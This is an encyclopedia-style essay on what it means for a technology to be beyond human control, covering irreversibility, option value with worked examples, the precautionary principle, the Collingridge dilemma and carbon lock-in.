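# Technologies beyond human control: irreversibility, containment and proliferation

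## What does it mean for a technology to be beyond human control?

A technology is ordinarily said to be beyond human control when people can no longer stop it, limit it or undo its effects. People have feared this since about the time of the first factories. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the best-known story of that fear, and *Autonomous Technology*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), collects later versions from writers as different as Karl Marx, the physicist Werner Heisenberg and the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. These writers did not all mean the same thing, and people who use the phrase today also have different dangers in mind, such as a poison that nobody can clean up or a weapon that no state will be the first to give up.

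Four cases help distinguish these meanings. In a letter to the *London Review of Books*, the engineer Adrian Bowyer (2017) uses a nuclear power station as his example of a controllable technology. The builder needs a large site, plenty of cooling water and a few billion pounds, so anyone who can withhold one of these has some control over the project. Bowyer calls the sharing of MP3 music files unstoppable. He also imagines altering a garden flower in his own kitchen so that it glows in the dark and attracts more pollinators; suppose that he then plants it outdoors and it sets seed. The last case is the household refrigerator, which for decades ran on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These gases damaged the ozone layer, though the refrigerator's makers did not intend this, as Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, points out in *Technology’s unintended consequences require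 a "containment" solution. But how?* (2023).

### Three properties under one phrase

People who call a technology "out of control" may mean that some of its effects are irreversible, either because undoing them is physically impossible or because the repair would cost more, or take longer, than anyone would accept. They can also mean that the technology keeps running or growing when someone tries to redirect it or shut it down. Sometimes they mean proliferation, the spread of a technology, or of the ability to make it, to more actors.

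Each of these can occur without the other two. A nuclear power station may have one owner, a reliable control room and a regulator who can close it at short notice, and still leave spent fuel that stays dangerous for many thousands of years. A communications satellite whose command receiver has failed can't be controlled by anyone, but it is only one satellite, and if it drifts for some months without hitting anything, it does no lasting harm. Hundreds of millions of people have cars, but Bowyer counts driving speed among the easy things to control, because fines cover the cost of radar cameras.

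Mixed cases are more common, and which remedy might work depends on the mix. Refrigerators spread to nearly every kitchen in rich countries, and the gas that leaked from them stays in the air for decades, but a fairly small number of chemical companies made that gas. Those companies were a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine, skill or supplier that a technology needs and that someone can restrict. Music files have no chokepoint once the songs are released, though copying them does not pollute the atmosphere.

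### What is under control, and whose control it is

"Controlling a technology" can refer to controlling the idea, the means of making the thing, the thing itself, its use, or its effects. People often control some of these but not others. The idea of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for generations, and governments that want to prevent new bombs concentrate on the means of making them: fissile material, special machinery, and people with tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and that written instructions do not convey. Thomas Edison controlled the phonograph itself but not how people used it. He meant it for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified, Suleyman reports, when most buyers wanted to play music. Nobody can recall the files of pirated songs, but the law still controls some uses of the music, since a court can make a radio station pay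 for what it broadcasts.

Whether a technology can be controlled also depends on who is trying to control it. A driver controls one car. Henry Ford could not prevent a car accident, to take another of Suleyman's examples, but a state can slow down every car on its roads. No single state could protect the ozone layer, but all of them together could do a good deal. In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, Elkus observes that the classic fables about control are told from the designer's point of view. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose work on feedback systems shaped much of the later debate, was fond of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to do his cleaning and cannot make it stop. Elkus compares this with the story of Jessica, a teenager with an old hand-me-down laptop and no money or time for security software. By the end, strangers are recording her through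 its camera, microphone and keyboard. The strangers control the laptop and Jessica does not, so calling it "out of control" is only meaningful if one says whose control is meant.

Control also has a technical and a political sense. A device is hard to control technically when its builders cannot guarantee that it will behave as they intend, and politically when it works well enough but the governments, armies and companies that decide about it cannot restrain one another, or themselves. The atomic bomb was a technical success, and better engineering would not have made it easier to control politically. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) recalls that the project carried on after Germany's surrender had removed its original reason, which he attributes mostly to momentum. A plan to place atomic work under an international agency then failed, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in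 1949, and by 1955 both powers had hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry.

### The main definitions

Bowyer places every technology on a continuum of controllability according to how much its builder needs from other people, since each need gives someone a means of control. He concludes that technologies should be debated in proportion to how controllable they are. In his view, discussing an uncontrollable technology in advance is pointless or worse, because anyone can go ahead whatever the debate decides, so the whole responsibility falls on the inventor. Bowyer says he publishes his beneficial inventions freely and does not even write down the harmful ones, which include a couple of weapons systems.

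The continuum is a good measure of access to the means of making a technology, but it does not measure the technology's effects, which is why a nuclear power station can sit at the safe end. It also treats whole fields as single objects. "Genetic engineering is uncontrollable" may be true of the man in his kitchen, but it is much less true of a seed company that needs permits, farmers and customers. The unwritten weapons are an awkward example for Bowyer, because he alone controls them completely until he publishes them. He is practicing restraint, a decision not to develop, deploy or share a technology that an actor could have and has some reason to want, and his restraint works only as long as nobody else has the same idea.

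Suleyman instead defines what it takes for a technology to count as under control. He describes containment as an "overarching ability" to keep a technology in check and, where necessary, to shut it down, whether its makers are still developing it or people are already using it. The definition usefully treats containment as an ability, so a society may contain a technology that it never chooses to shut down. It also applies at several stages, so a society that fails to contain an idea may still be able to contain its development or use. However, the definition does not specify who must have this ability, and it sets a high bar that few widely used technologies fully meet. Suleyman's further claims, about the incentives that drive technologies to spread and how rarely anyone has contained one, need separate evidence.

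Winner and the French thinker Jacques Ellul, on whom he builds, are concerned with something much broader. Ellul's *la technique* covers all the methods, in every field of activity, that people have developed by reason and use for their efficiency, so it includes filing systems as well as turbines. He argues that *la technique* as a whole now follows its own laws. Winner uses "autonomous technology" more loosely, as a label for every claim that technology has escaped human control, and asks which ordinary beliefs such claims challenge. He finds that people used to assume that they understand best what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that tools are neutral. He thinks all three assumptions have become doubtful. Most people can neither explain nor repair the machines they depend on. Large networks expand with a momentum that no one seems to direct. People also adjust their goals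 to fit the means they have, which Winner calls reverse adaptation.

This view concerns technology as a whole rather than particular devices. Wha-Chul Son, in the encyclopedia entry *Autonomous Technology*, discusses the bicycle, the standard counterexample. A nineteenth-century design with a large front wheel lost out because riders came to think of the bicycle as transport rather than sport, which suggests that society chooses its technology. Son replies that the example does not refute the view, because people may freely choose one computer program over another while believing that computing will advance whatever they do. The view is also not quite the same as technological determinism, the family of views on which technology develops along a path that societies do little to choose. Winner concludes that technology is only semiautonomous, because people let it drift by ignoring its politics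 and could regain some control over it.

Refrigerators illustrate this difference in scale. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs, and industry filled new refrigerators with other manufactured gases, several of which warm the climate. Anyone who believes that people can control technology can cite the phase-out as evidence. Ellul could reply that one technical fix had replaced another and the system had continued undisturbed. Both would be right, which suggests that they are answering different questions. The example also suggests a weakness in Ellul's thesis, since it is hard to name an event that would count against it. The thesis is too broad for deciding whether people can still control a given technology.

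Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics in mind. He argued that these technologies differ from earlier ones because their products can copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. A technology is self-spreading in this sense if, after release, it makes further copies of itself without further human action. Joy also had a second worry, which he did not clearly separate from the first, that knowledge alone would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, and biological and chemical weapons programs tended to be large undertakings. He thought the newer technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials.

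In *Don't Count Society Out*, their reply to Joy, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2001) distinguish between a technology falling into malicious hands and one getting out of hand altogether, and they take Joy to be more concerned with the second. The distinction matters because a state can watch, deter or arrest a person who misuses a device, but these measures have no effect on an organism that is already breeding. Brown and Duguid do not accept that the ability to copy itself is enough to put a technology beyond control, because anything that reproduces depends on a material environment that limits it. Control can also be lost over a technology that does not copy itself. Millions of people copied music files, for example, and the copying was effectively impossible to stop.

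The philosopher Jan Schmidt argues in *Technology and the future* (2022) that the loss of control begins earlier, in the design. Engineers traditionally built for stability, so that the same input gave the same output. FreedomLab's *Today's class of uncontrollable technology* (2020) gives the production-line car as the typical example. In what Schmidt calls "late-modern technology", engineers try to harness self-organization, in which a system forms new structures and behavior from within, as living things do. His main case is synthetic biology, the engineering of new organisms, but he sees the same ambition in artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. Engineers want the novelty, but it comes with results they cannot predict in detail and a system they cannot separate from its surroundings, which makes the system hard to control from outside. Schmidt's earlier article, *Prospective Technology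 Assessment of Synthetic Biology* (2016), describes a "control dialectic" in which late-modern societies lose their ability to control the material world the more they seem to command it.

Schmidt's argument is conditional, because he doubts whether the field can deliver everything its promoters promise. Even if it can, he has described only one of several ways to lose control of a technology. A technology can also escape control while remaining stable and predictable, like the MP3 file, which does exactly what its designers intended every time, for everybody.

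### A working definition

A technology is beyond control to the extent that no available actor can stop, limit or undo its spread or effects in the time that matters and with sacrifices the actor would accept. This definition keeps Bowyer's degrees and Suleyman's stages, allows for effects that outlast the device, and specifies who is supposed to be in control, all of which a usable definition must do.

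The word "available" excludes actors that do not exist. A world government could perhaps ban many things, but there isn't one, and all states together count as an actor only where they manage to act together. Availability also depends on knowledge, which is the part of Winner's point about people not understanding what they have made that still applies here. The companies that filled refrigerators with CFCs could have stopped at any time, but for decades they did not know they had a reason to.

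The time limit is there because a slow remedy may come too late to work. If an organism doubles its numbers every month, a committee that reports in two years does not count as an available actor. Control is easy early on, when one inventor or laboratory holds the only copy, but that is also when people know least about what the technology will do. This difficulty is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

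The clause on cost is the most open to dispute. Joy quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber, in which people come to rely on machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide. These people can still turn the machines off, but the technology is entrenched, meaning that it has become harder and more expensive to change as society has come to depend on it. Under a stricter definition, they would still have control and merely decline to use it. But that definition would leave hardly anything beyond control except released gases and breeding organisms. Even music sharing would be controllable, because a government could shut down the internet.

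If the definition takes into account the sacrifices that control would require, people can say "we could not" when they mean "we did not want to". Winner reports that Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending whom Winner also quotes, objected to this whole way of speaking: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." The definition partly addresses his objection, because anyone who says that a technology is beyond control must name the actor and the sacrifice involved. Others can then ask whether the sacrifice was really too great, and who would have made it.

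By this definition, the power station is mostly within human control, because a government can refuse it, limit it or close it. Brown and Duguid recall that experts in 1974 expected some 4,000 nuclear plants in the United States by the end of the century, but unforeseen technical problems, public protest and regulation kept the number to about 100. The only exception is the spent fuel, which people can store and guard but can't make decay faster.

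Record companies, courts and states could not stop people from copying the music files by any means they were willing to use, so the files' spread was beyond control. The effects were easier to control, because cheap streaming later drew many listeners away from piracy even though nobody recovered the files already copied.

Whether anyone can control the glowing flower changes over time. On the day of planting, the gardener can pull it up. If it survives the winter and seeds itself along the lane, a determined local authority might still get rid of it. If it establishes itself across a region or crosses with wild relatives, probably no one can. It may also die in the first frost, as garden plants do. No one knows at planting which of these will happen, so calling the flower uncontrollable at that point is a prediction.

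No household or single government could control the spread of CFCs, but governments acting together under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 largely ended production. They could not remove the gas already in the air, so they could only wait for its effects to subside.

### Two objections

On this definition every technology is partly uncontrollable, but the term is still useful, just as it is useful to call some objects hot even though all objects have a temperature. The objection is stronger against a single scale of controllability. Bowyer's continuum has to rank a nuclear power station, whose waste lasts for millennia, against a song that anyone can copy but that hurts only some people's income. The working definition does not, because the answer depends on whether the question is about spread or effects, and sometimes there is no overall ranking. Comparisons make sense when the actor, the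 period and the stage are the same for both technologies.

The other objection is that people lose control and then regain it, so "beyond control" describes how people feel more than it states a fact. Genetically engineered crops are the best example. Brown and Duguid write that by the late 1990s the industry looked unstoppable to both supporters and opponents. Soon European groups had put up legal and regulatory barriers, Indian protesters had attacked seed companies, and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds. One supporter told the *New York Times* that food biotechnology was dead. That was also wrong, since most of the corn and soybeans American farmers grow today are engineered. Both judgments went out of date within a few years, so a claim that something is beyond control should include a date as well as an actor.

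Lost control does not always return, and it may return only in part. Europeans regained a say over planting and selling, which people do afresh each season and can stop doing. Recovering what had already been released was harder. Traces of StarLink, a variety of engineered corn, turned up where buyers did not want them, and the grain company Archer Daniels Midland had to reject whole carloads for fear of contamination. Licensing StarLink had brought its owner, Aventis CropScience, less than a million dollars, while dealing with the contaminated crops was costing the firm hundreds of millions.

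## When is a consequence irreversible?

Whether the release of StarLink corn was irreversible, or only very expensive to reverse, depends on how "irreversible" is defined. In one sense every event is irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of Jones, who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never get the afternoon back. A government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, but it can't go back and use the land for something else in May. A useful definition therefore has to cover only some losses.

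Many researchers who rely on the concept of irreversibility do not define it. For *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (2024), Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues screened the full text of 996 scientific articles and found 91 that made substantive use of irreversibility or reversibility. About three quarters of the 91 gave no definition.

In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Neil Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. For each, he asks what sort of thing it applies to and whether it only describes that thing or partly evaluates it. Everyday cases illustrate the differences. A physicist who calls the spread of perfume through a room irreversible means that the perfume won't return to the bottle on its own, and passes no judgment on it. A doctor who calls a patient's blindness irreversible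 assumes that sight is the condition to return to. An economist who calls an investment irreversible means that the investor can't get the money back, whether or not the project does well.

Arguments about technology can slide from the physicist's sense of "irreversible" to the doctor's. Steam escaping from a kettle is as irreversible as perfume escaping from a bottle, so physical irreversibility alone is no reason to worry. Sunstein makes the same point with the example of pulling a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible, though nobody thinks wisdom teeth need special protection. An irreversible change justifies unusual precautions only if it is for the worse and fairly large.

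### Impossible, too expensive or too late

Some losses, such as death or the extinction of a species, are physically irreversible because no amount of money or time would undo them. Buhr and colleagues call this categorical irreversibility and contrast it with relative irreversibility, which holds only on a scale of time or space that people have reason to care about.

More often, people could undo the damage, but only at a prohibitive cost. Sunstein notes that people can restore even a lost forest, so he suspects that reversibility is a continuum of costs, with no clear line between reversible and irreversible damage. It is also easy to underestimate how much repair is needed. A lake may turn murky when the fertilizer in it passes a certain level, then clear only after the fertilizer falls far below that level. Ecologists call this lag hysteresis.

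Recovery can also come too late. Buhr and colleagues compare two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In its fifth assessment, the panel called a change irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the change itself had taken. In the sixth, it compared recovery time with whatever time scale is of interest. CFCs thinned the ozone layer within a few decades and it is recovering more slowly than that, so the damage may be irreversible under the older definition. Under the newer one, the damage is reversible for someone planning for the next two centuries, but irreversible for someone worried about skin cancer this summer.

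Choosing the time scale is therefore partly an ethical decision. Buhr and colleagues discuss two influential studies of climate tipping points that distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a hundred years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The choice also has practical effects, because officials may give up on an ecosystem that scientists have called irreversibly damaged, or delay protecting one described as recoverable.

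In an article that treats nuclear energy as a social experiment, Bergen calls a technology reversible if people can stop developing and using it and can also undo its undesirable consequences. A country that closes its reactors meets the first condition but not the second, because it still has the spent fuel.

### Two reasons to care

Sunstein finds two reasons why people care about irreversibility besides the size of the loss. If irreversibility only made a loss bigger, we would have little need for a separate concept.

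A loss can be irreversible because nothing can substitute for what was lost. Someone who mourns the loss of a species of tiger would not feel compensated by a sum of money. An artificial watercourse does not replace a wild river, because people valued the river partly for its origins and history. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable with money. Sunstein adds that this does not make them infinitely valuable. People love their friends, but there are limits to what they will pay to visit them. In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein allows that a loss can be irreparable even when something can be done about it, if what can be done is not enough.

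The other reason is that whoever takes an irreversible step gives up the chance to choose differently after learning more. Keeping a choice open until more is known has a value of its own, called option value, and people often pay for it. An investor may buy land whose gold is too expensive to mine, in case mining gets cheaper.

One of these reasons can apply without the other. A city that demolishes the last building by a famous architect, knowing exactly what it is destroying, loses something irreplaceable but gives up no chance to learn. A company that pours the concrete for a factory it may not need gives up the chance to find out first whether it needs it, even though the factory is not unique.

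American environmental law draws on both. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must describe any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that courts should often halt a project whose sponsors had skipped this step, even before it had harmed anything. A late report changes little because officials are less willing to tear down a nearly complete project than one that has only started, which is a small-scale form of entrenchment.

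### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the theory of option value in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for wilderness recreation or let loggers clear it. Logging is effectively irreversible, and the officials do not yet know how much people will value the forest later. Arrow and Fisher showed that the officials should count the lost option as a cost of logging. Claude Henry also developed the idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). The argument holds even for officials who care only about the average result.

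Fisher later listed three conditions that must hold for option value to exist: the costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty is likely to shrink with time, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. The OECD defines this value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

In a hypothetical example, a government can deploy a technology now or wait for one period. Deploying now yields an immediate benefit of 10. The technology then either turns out well, with probability 0.6, and yields another 40, or turns out badly, with probability 0.4, and causes a loss of 50. Nobody can undo the deployment. If the government waits, it gives up the 10.

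| Choice | At once | If it turns out well (0.6) | If it turns out badly (0.4) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy now | 10 | +40 | −50 | 14 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, then decide | 0 | +40 | 0 | 24 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 0 | +40 | −50 | 4 |

The expected value of deploying now is 10 + (0.6 × 40) − (0.4 × 50), or 14. This is positive, so a government that compares it only with never deploying will deploy. A government that waits and learns will deploy only in the good case, which gives an expected value of 0.6 × 40, or 24. If it waits and learns nothing, it faces the same gamble a period later without the 10, which gives an expected value of 24 − 20, or 4. The option value is the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it, 24 − 4, or 20, which equals the expected loss that learning allows the government to avoid.

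Ben Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated the matching rule for business investment. A firm should commit to a project only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. By the same rule, the government in the example should wait, because deferring costs 10 and the information is worth 20.

Other sources may give a different number for "option value". *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes the measure environmental economists use, usually called quasi-option value, from one that came out of the study of investment. Quasi-option value here is 20. The investment measure is the gain from being able to postpone the decision rather than having to make it today, which here is 24 − 14 = 10.

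The example also shows how a high cost can amount to irreversibility. Suppose the government could pay to undo a bad deployment before the harm occurred. At a price of 25, deploying now would be worth 10 + 24 − 10 = 24, the same as waiting. If undoing it cost less than 25, the government should deploy now and keep the money ready. If it cost more than 50, nobody would pay, and the deployment would be irreversible in practice even though the repair was physically possible.

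### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that waiting reveals whether the technology is good or bad. Suppose instead that the government runs a trial that is right three times in four, and deploys only if the result is favorable. On average, it gains 0.6 × 0.75 × 40, or 18, from good technologies that pass, and loses 0.4 × 0.25 × 50, or 5, from bad ones that pass. Waiting is therefore worth 13, slightly less than deploying at once. A trial has to be right about 77 percent of the time to be worth the delay.

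Some effects appear only after a technology is in wide use, as in the Collingridge dilemma. A government that could learn nothing without deploying would get only the 4 by waiting. It may then be sensible to start with a small deployment that can still be reversed, but the table omits this option because it treats deployment as all or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard conclusions need modifying when development can be partial.

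The example also ignores discounting, so a benefit next period counts as much as one today, and it assumes that gains can make up for losses. If the −50 stands for an extinct species, the arithmetic still works but leaves out the concern behind Sunstein's first reason.

### When someone else may deploy

So far the government has been the only one deciding, but suppose there is also a rival who will deploy during the waiting period, before anyone has learned anything, with probability q. If the rival holds back, waiting is worth 24 as before. If the rival deploys, the government misses the immediate 10 but still shares in whatever follows, which is worth 4. Waiting is therefore worth 24(1 − q) + 4q, or 24 − 20q. Deploying first is still worth 14, so it is the better choice when q exceeds 0.5.

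Several independent rivals can raise q past that point even when each is unlikely to act. If seven rivals each have a one-in-ten chance of deploying, the chance that at least one does is about 52 percent. The government would then do best to release a technology it would have held back if it had no rivals.

This result assumes that both sides share the later effects, good and bad, whoever deploys. That assumption fits a gas that mixes into the atmosphere or an organism that crosses borders fairly well, but it fits a dangerous factory poorly, because an explosion would mostly harm the country that built it. If the effects stayed with whoever deployed, the government could wait and still expect 24 whatever the rival did, and it could learn from the rival's experience without bearing the harm. The calculation also assumes that a second deployment adds no further harm and that the first to deploy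 keeps all of the immediate benefit.

The larger the possible disaster, the surer the government must be that its rival would deploy before going first makes sense. If the bad case meant a loss of 500 instead of 50, it would need to be more than 95 percent sure. Going first gains it 10 for certain, but also causes the disaster in some cases where the rival would have held back, and a larger disaster makes those cases worse. Someone who says "they will do it anyway" about a catastrophic technology therefore needs to be nearly certain, and people are seldom that certain about their rivals.

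The formula also treats q as fixed. A real rival may be deploying only because it expects the government to deploy, in which case a believable promise to wait could lower q. Without such a promise, each side can use the same arithmetic to justify going first, which is one way races between states begin.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

Refusal is often less safe than the example suggests, because the government may be unable to deploy later, or unable to do so to the same effect. Sunstein mentions air pollution that would kill 200 people a year. If a new filter would save them, 200 people would die for each year of further testing, and no later decision could bring them back. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes more generally that delay often reduces the total benefit and sometimes eliminates the opportunity altogether. In the worked example, if waiting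 reduced the later gain from 40 to less than about 23, the government should deploy at once.

It also matters who loses from waiting. Sunstein writes that some of the risks of genetic engineering are irreversible, but that its benefits are likely to be greatest in poor countries. A rich country that insists on waiting may keep its own options open while people in poor countries lose harvests.

Precautions can also be irreversible in the economists' sense. The OECD gives fishing fleets as an example of an irreversible investment, because a trawler is not much use for anything else. Regulation often forces companies to buy similarly specialized equipment, and they can't recover the money if the danger turns out to be small. In such cases, option value counts in favor of postponing the precaution.

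In climate policy, both warming and the investments made to prevent it can be irreversible. The judge Richard Posner, whom Sunstein discusses, argued for modest early cuts in emissions to keep open the option of slowing warming more cheaply later. Greenhouse gases accumulate, so waiting makes the task harder. But power stations are expensive and last for decades, and some economists concluded that uncertainty was a reason to invest less in cutting emissions until more was known. Fisher himself thought that the theory of option value alone could not settle which view was right. Sunstein sides with early action because of a factual judgment that the irreversible losses from warming are larger than the irreversible costs of preventing it.

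Whether irreversibility favors a smaller or larger policy can depend on ordinary details of cost. Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, began with a case in which it favors a smaller policy than a short-sighted planner would choose. When he let costs change over time, for instance by adding a fixed cost for enlarging the project later, the best policy could be smaller, larger or the same size.

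### When learning does not favor restraint

Later theorists found that the prospect of learning more is not guaranteed to lead people to keep more options open, even when only one side of the decision is irreversible. Arrow, Fisher and Henry had mostly considered choices that were all or nothing, or whose benefits rose at a constant rate. Many real choices are about how much to do, such as how much of a possibly toxic chemical to use this year. Larry Epstein studied such choices in 1980 and gave a condition under which the prospect of learning does lead people to keep more options open. When the condition fails, the prospect of learning may not have this effect. Alistair and David Ulph (1997) applied this work to global warming and found that the standard result did not automatically hold.

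Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) model people who consume a good that may cause damage later, while scientists gradually find out how bad the damage is. The prospect of better science has two opposing effects on how much people consume now. People who will know more later can adjust later, so they have less need to be careful today. But the news may also be bad, and cautious people consume less now in case it is.

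Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Economists describe these with a utility function u, which gives their satisfaction from each level of consumption. Absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, measures how much people dislike a gamble. Prudence, −u‴/u″, measures how much they save because the future is uncertain. Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of learning leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion.

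The condition that prudence be more than twice absolute risk aversion is stricter than it sounds. In the most common family of utility functions, a single number γ describes a person's aversion to risk. At consumption c, absolute risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition holds only if γ is less than 1. Economists often assume that γ is 1 or more. If it is, expecting scientists to know more soon gives people no reason to cut back sooner, though they may have other good reasons to do so, such as the expected damage itself.

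*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, by contrast, concludes that the original result holds more widely than economists had generally recognized, including whenever keeping more flexibility makes information more valuable. It also finds that the result fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between the present and the future. The worked example still holds because the choice is all or nothing and the government cares only about expected value. But "we will know more later" is a weaker argument for restraint when the question is how much of something to use.

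### The precautionary principle

Governments have written concern about irreversibility into law mainly through the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against a danger before the evidence is complete. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive for such rules is that people have ignored early warnings until the damage was done.

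The Rio version rules out only one excuse for delay and leaves other questions open, including what counts as cost-effective. Its wording is a little careless, since "serious or irreversible" also covers harms that are irreversible but trivial, such as losing a wisdom tooth. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III, whom Buhr and colleagues quote, held a stronger version, that people should not disturb an ecosystem in a way they could not later put right if they wished.

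Sunstein has long objected to strong versions of the precautionary principle. He argues that most decisions carry risks on all sides, so a rule against taking any risk "will be paralyzing" and would forbid even doing nothing. A country that gives up coal because of the climate, for example, may build nuclear plants, which bring irreversible dangers of their own. American courts faced this problem in a dispute over a logging road. Environmental harm normally counted in favor of an injunction, but stopping the road would have kept loggers from removing diseased trees, and the infection could have spread through the national forests.

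The objection is decisive against a rule that bans all irreversible risks, but much weaker against Sunstein's own replacement, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators would compare the irreversible losses on each side, then pay a limited premium to keep their options open while they learn. A critic could fairly reply that this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis with option value included, and redundancy is a standard objection to precautionary principles.

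Still, Sunstein suggests that a precautionary rule may protect officials from the lobbying, short-sightedness and weak will they are exposed to when they decide case by case. He calls this benefit precommitment value. It is almost the opposite of option value, because it comes from deliberately giving up flexibility. The two can conflict directly when a technology is dangerous. A moratorium that lawmakers can lift next year keeps open the option of deploying the technology, but for the same reason it gives a rival little assurance that the lawmakers will wait.

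## Why do technologies in wide use become hard to change?

The government in the worked example made a single decision about whether to deploy, but most technologies spread through many small decisions. No official ever had to choose between an America with cars and one without them, and by the time anyone could have described that choice properly, the roads and suburbs were already there. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology policy scholar David Collingridge argued that this timing creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to control a technology.

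To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that people seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at once. While a technology is new, they could change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 people could still change its design and use fairly easily, but they could not foresee smog or the social effects of mass driving. Today those effects are easy to see but very hard to change.

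Edward Parson (2016) observes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the benefits of a new technology are usually concrete, immediate and private, while the harms are more often delayed, diffuse and shared. For example, a driver enjoys a new car the day he buys it, but smog forms only once a few hundred thousand other people are driving too.

### Decisions that are cheap to correct

Collingridge thought that a common response to the dilemma, trying to predict better, would fail because in the early years nobody can list all of a technology's possible effects, let alone give each one a probability such as the 0.6 in the worked example. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people can discover that a decision was wrong but can't prove in advance that it is right. He therefore argued that they should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they could notice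 a mistake quickly and cheaply, it would do little damage in the meantime, and they could fix it quickly and cheaply.

In practice this means keeping several technologies going and building in small units where possible. When nobody knows what a remedy would cost, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they turn out badly. Genus and Stirling list his warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Large units are often cheaper per unit of output if the decision to build them was right, but they take longer and cost more to abandon if it was wrong.

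Collingridge's study of energy planning describes a mistake that is hard to notice, which he called the hedging circle. When planners decide how much generating capacity a country will need, they worry mainly about supplying too little, so they assume generous growth in the economy and in demand. They then order more of the few kinds of large, centralized power station that make up the existing system. Once the stations are running, electricity is plentiful and people use more of it. This extra demand, which the planners' own building helped to create, makes the forecast look accurate, so they make the next one in the same way. Saving energy or building smaller local plants always looks riskier, because either might fall short of the expected demand.

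Long lead times make errors in forecasting demand larger. Suppose planners expect demand to grow by 7 percent a year, but it grows by 2 percent. If a station takes ten years to build, they will have planned for almost twice today's demand when they need only 22 percent more, leaving them with about 61 percent too much capacity. If a station takes two years, the same mistake leaves them with 10 percent too much, and they can correct the next order.

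Croy objects that following Collingridge's advice requires the kind of prediction Collingridge rules out. Flexibility costs money, and a developer who doesn't know how bad the mistakes will be can't tell how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Delay does harm too, for instance in the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy concludes that total ignorance would be a reason to choose at random, but that people usually have some ability to predict. They could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 much better than those of the car in 1908. He recommends only that some of the options under development always be easy to correct.

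Croy is right about the cost of flexibility, but Collingridge's advice is still useful for comparing two designs. Without knowing what will go wrong with either, an engineer can see that one plant takes ten years to build and another takes two. If they cost about the same, the engineer can easily choose the quicker one. If the quicker plant costs twice as much, the engineer needs some estimate of the possible harm to decide.

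### What holds a technology in place

Money already spent is the simplest cause of entrenchment. Suppose that electricity from a coal plant costs 6 cents a unit, 3 for fuel and 3 for construction, and that electricity from a cleaner plant costs 5 cents in total. A company deciding what to build will choose the cleaner plant, but a company that already owns the coal plant will keep running it, because the construction money is spent and the fuel costs only 3 cents. The better technology will replace the old one only if its total cost is less than the old one's running cost, or once the old one wears out.

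Waiting for existing equipment to wear out can take decades. In *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure* (2010), Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews estimated that if nobody built another device that burns fossil fuel, but people ran the existing ones to the end of their normal lives, those devices would emit about 496 billion tons of carbon dioxide by 2060. In 2019, Dan Tong and colleagues used a similar method and got a higher figure, about 658 billion tons, because people had kept building such devices.

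Gregory Unruh, who coined the term "carbon lock-in", argued that fossil fuel systems are hard to replace partly because of sunk capital and partly because they developed together with the institutions around them. Governments regulated the networks and guaranteed their service, and households arranged their lives around cheap fuel. Unruh thought this explained why technologies that would cut both carbon emissions and costs spread so slowly.

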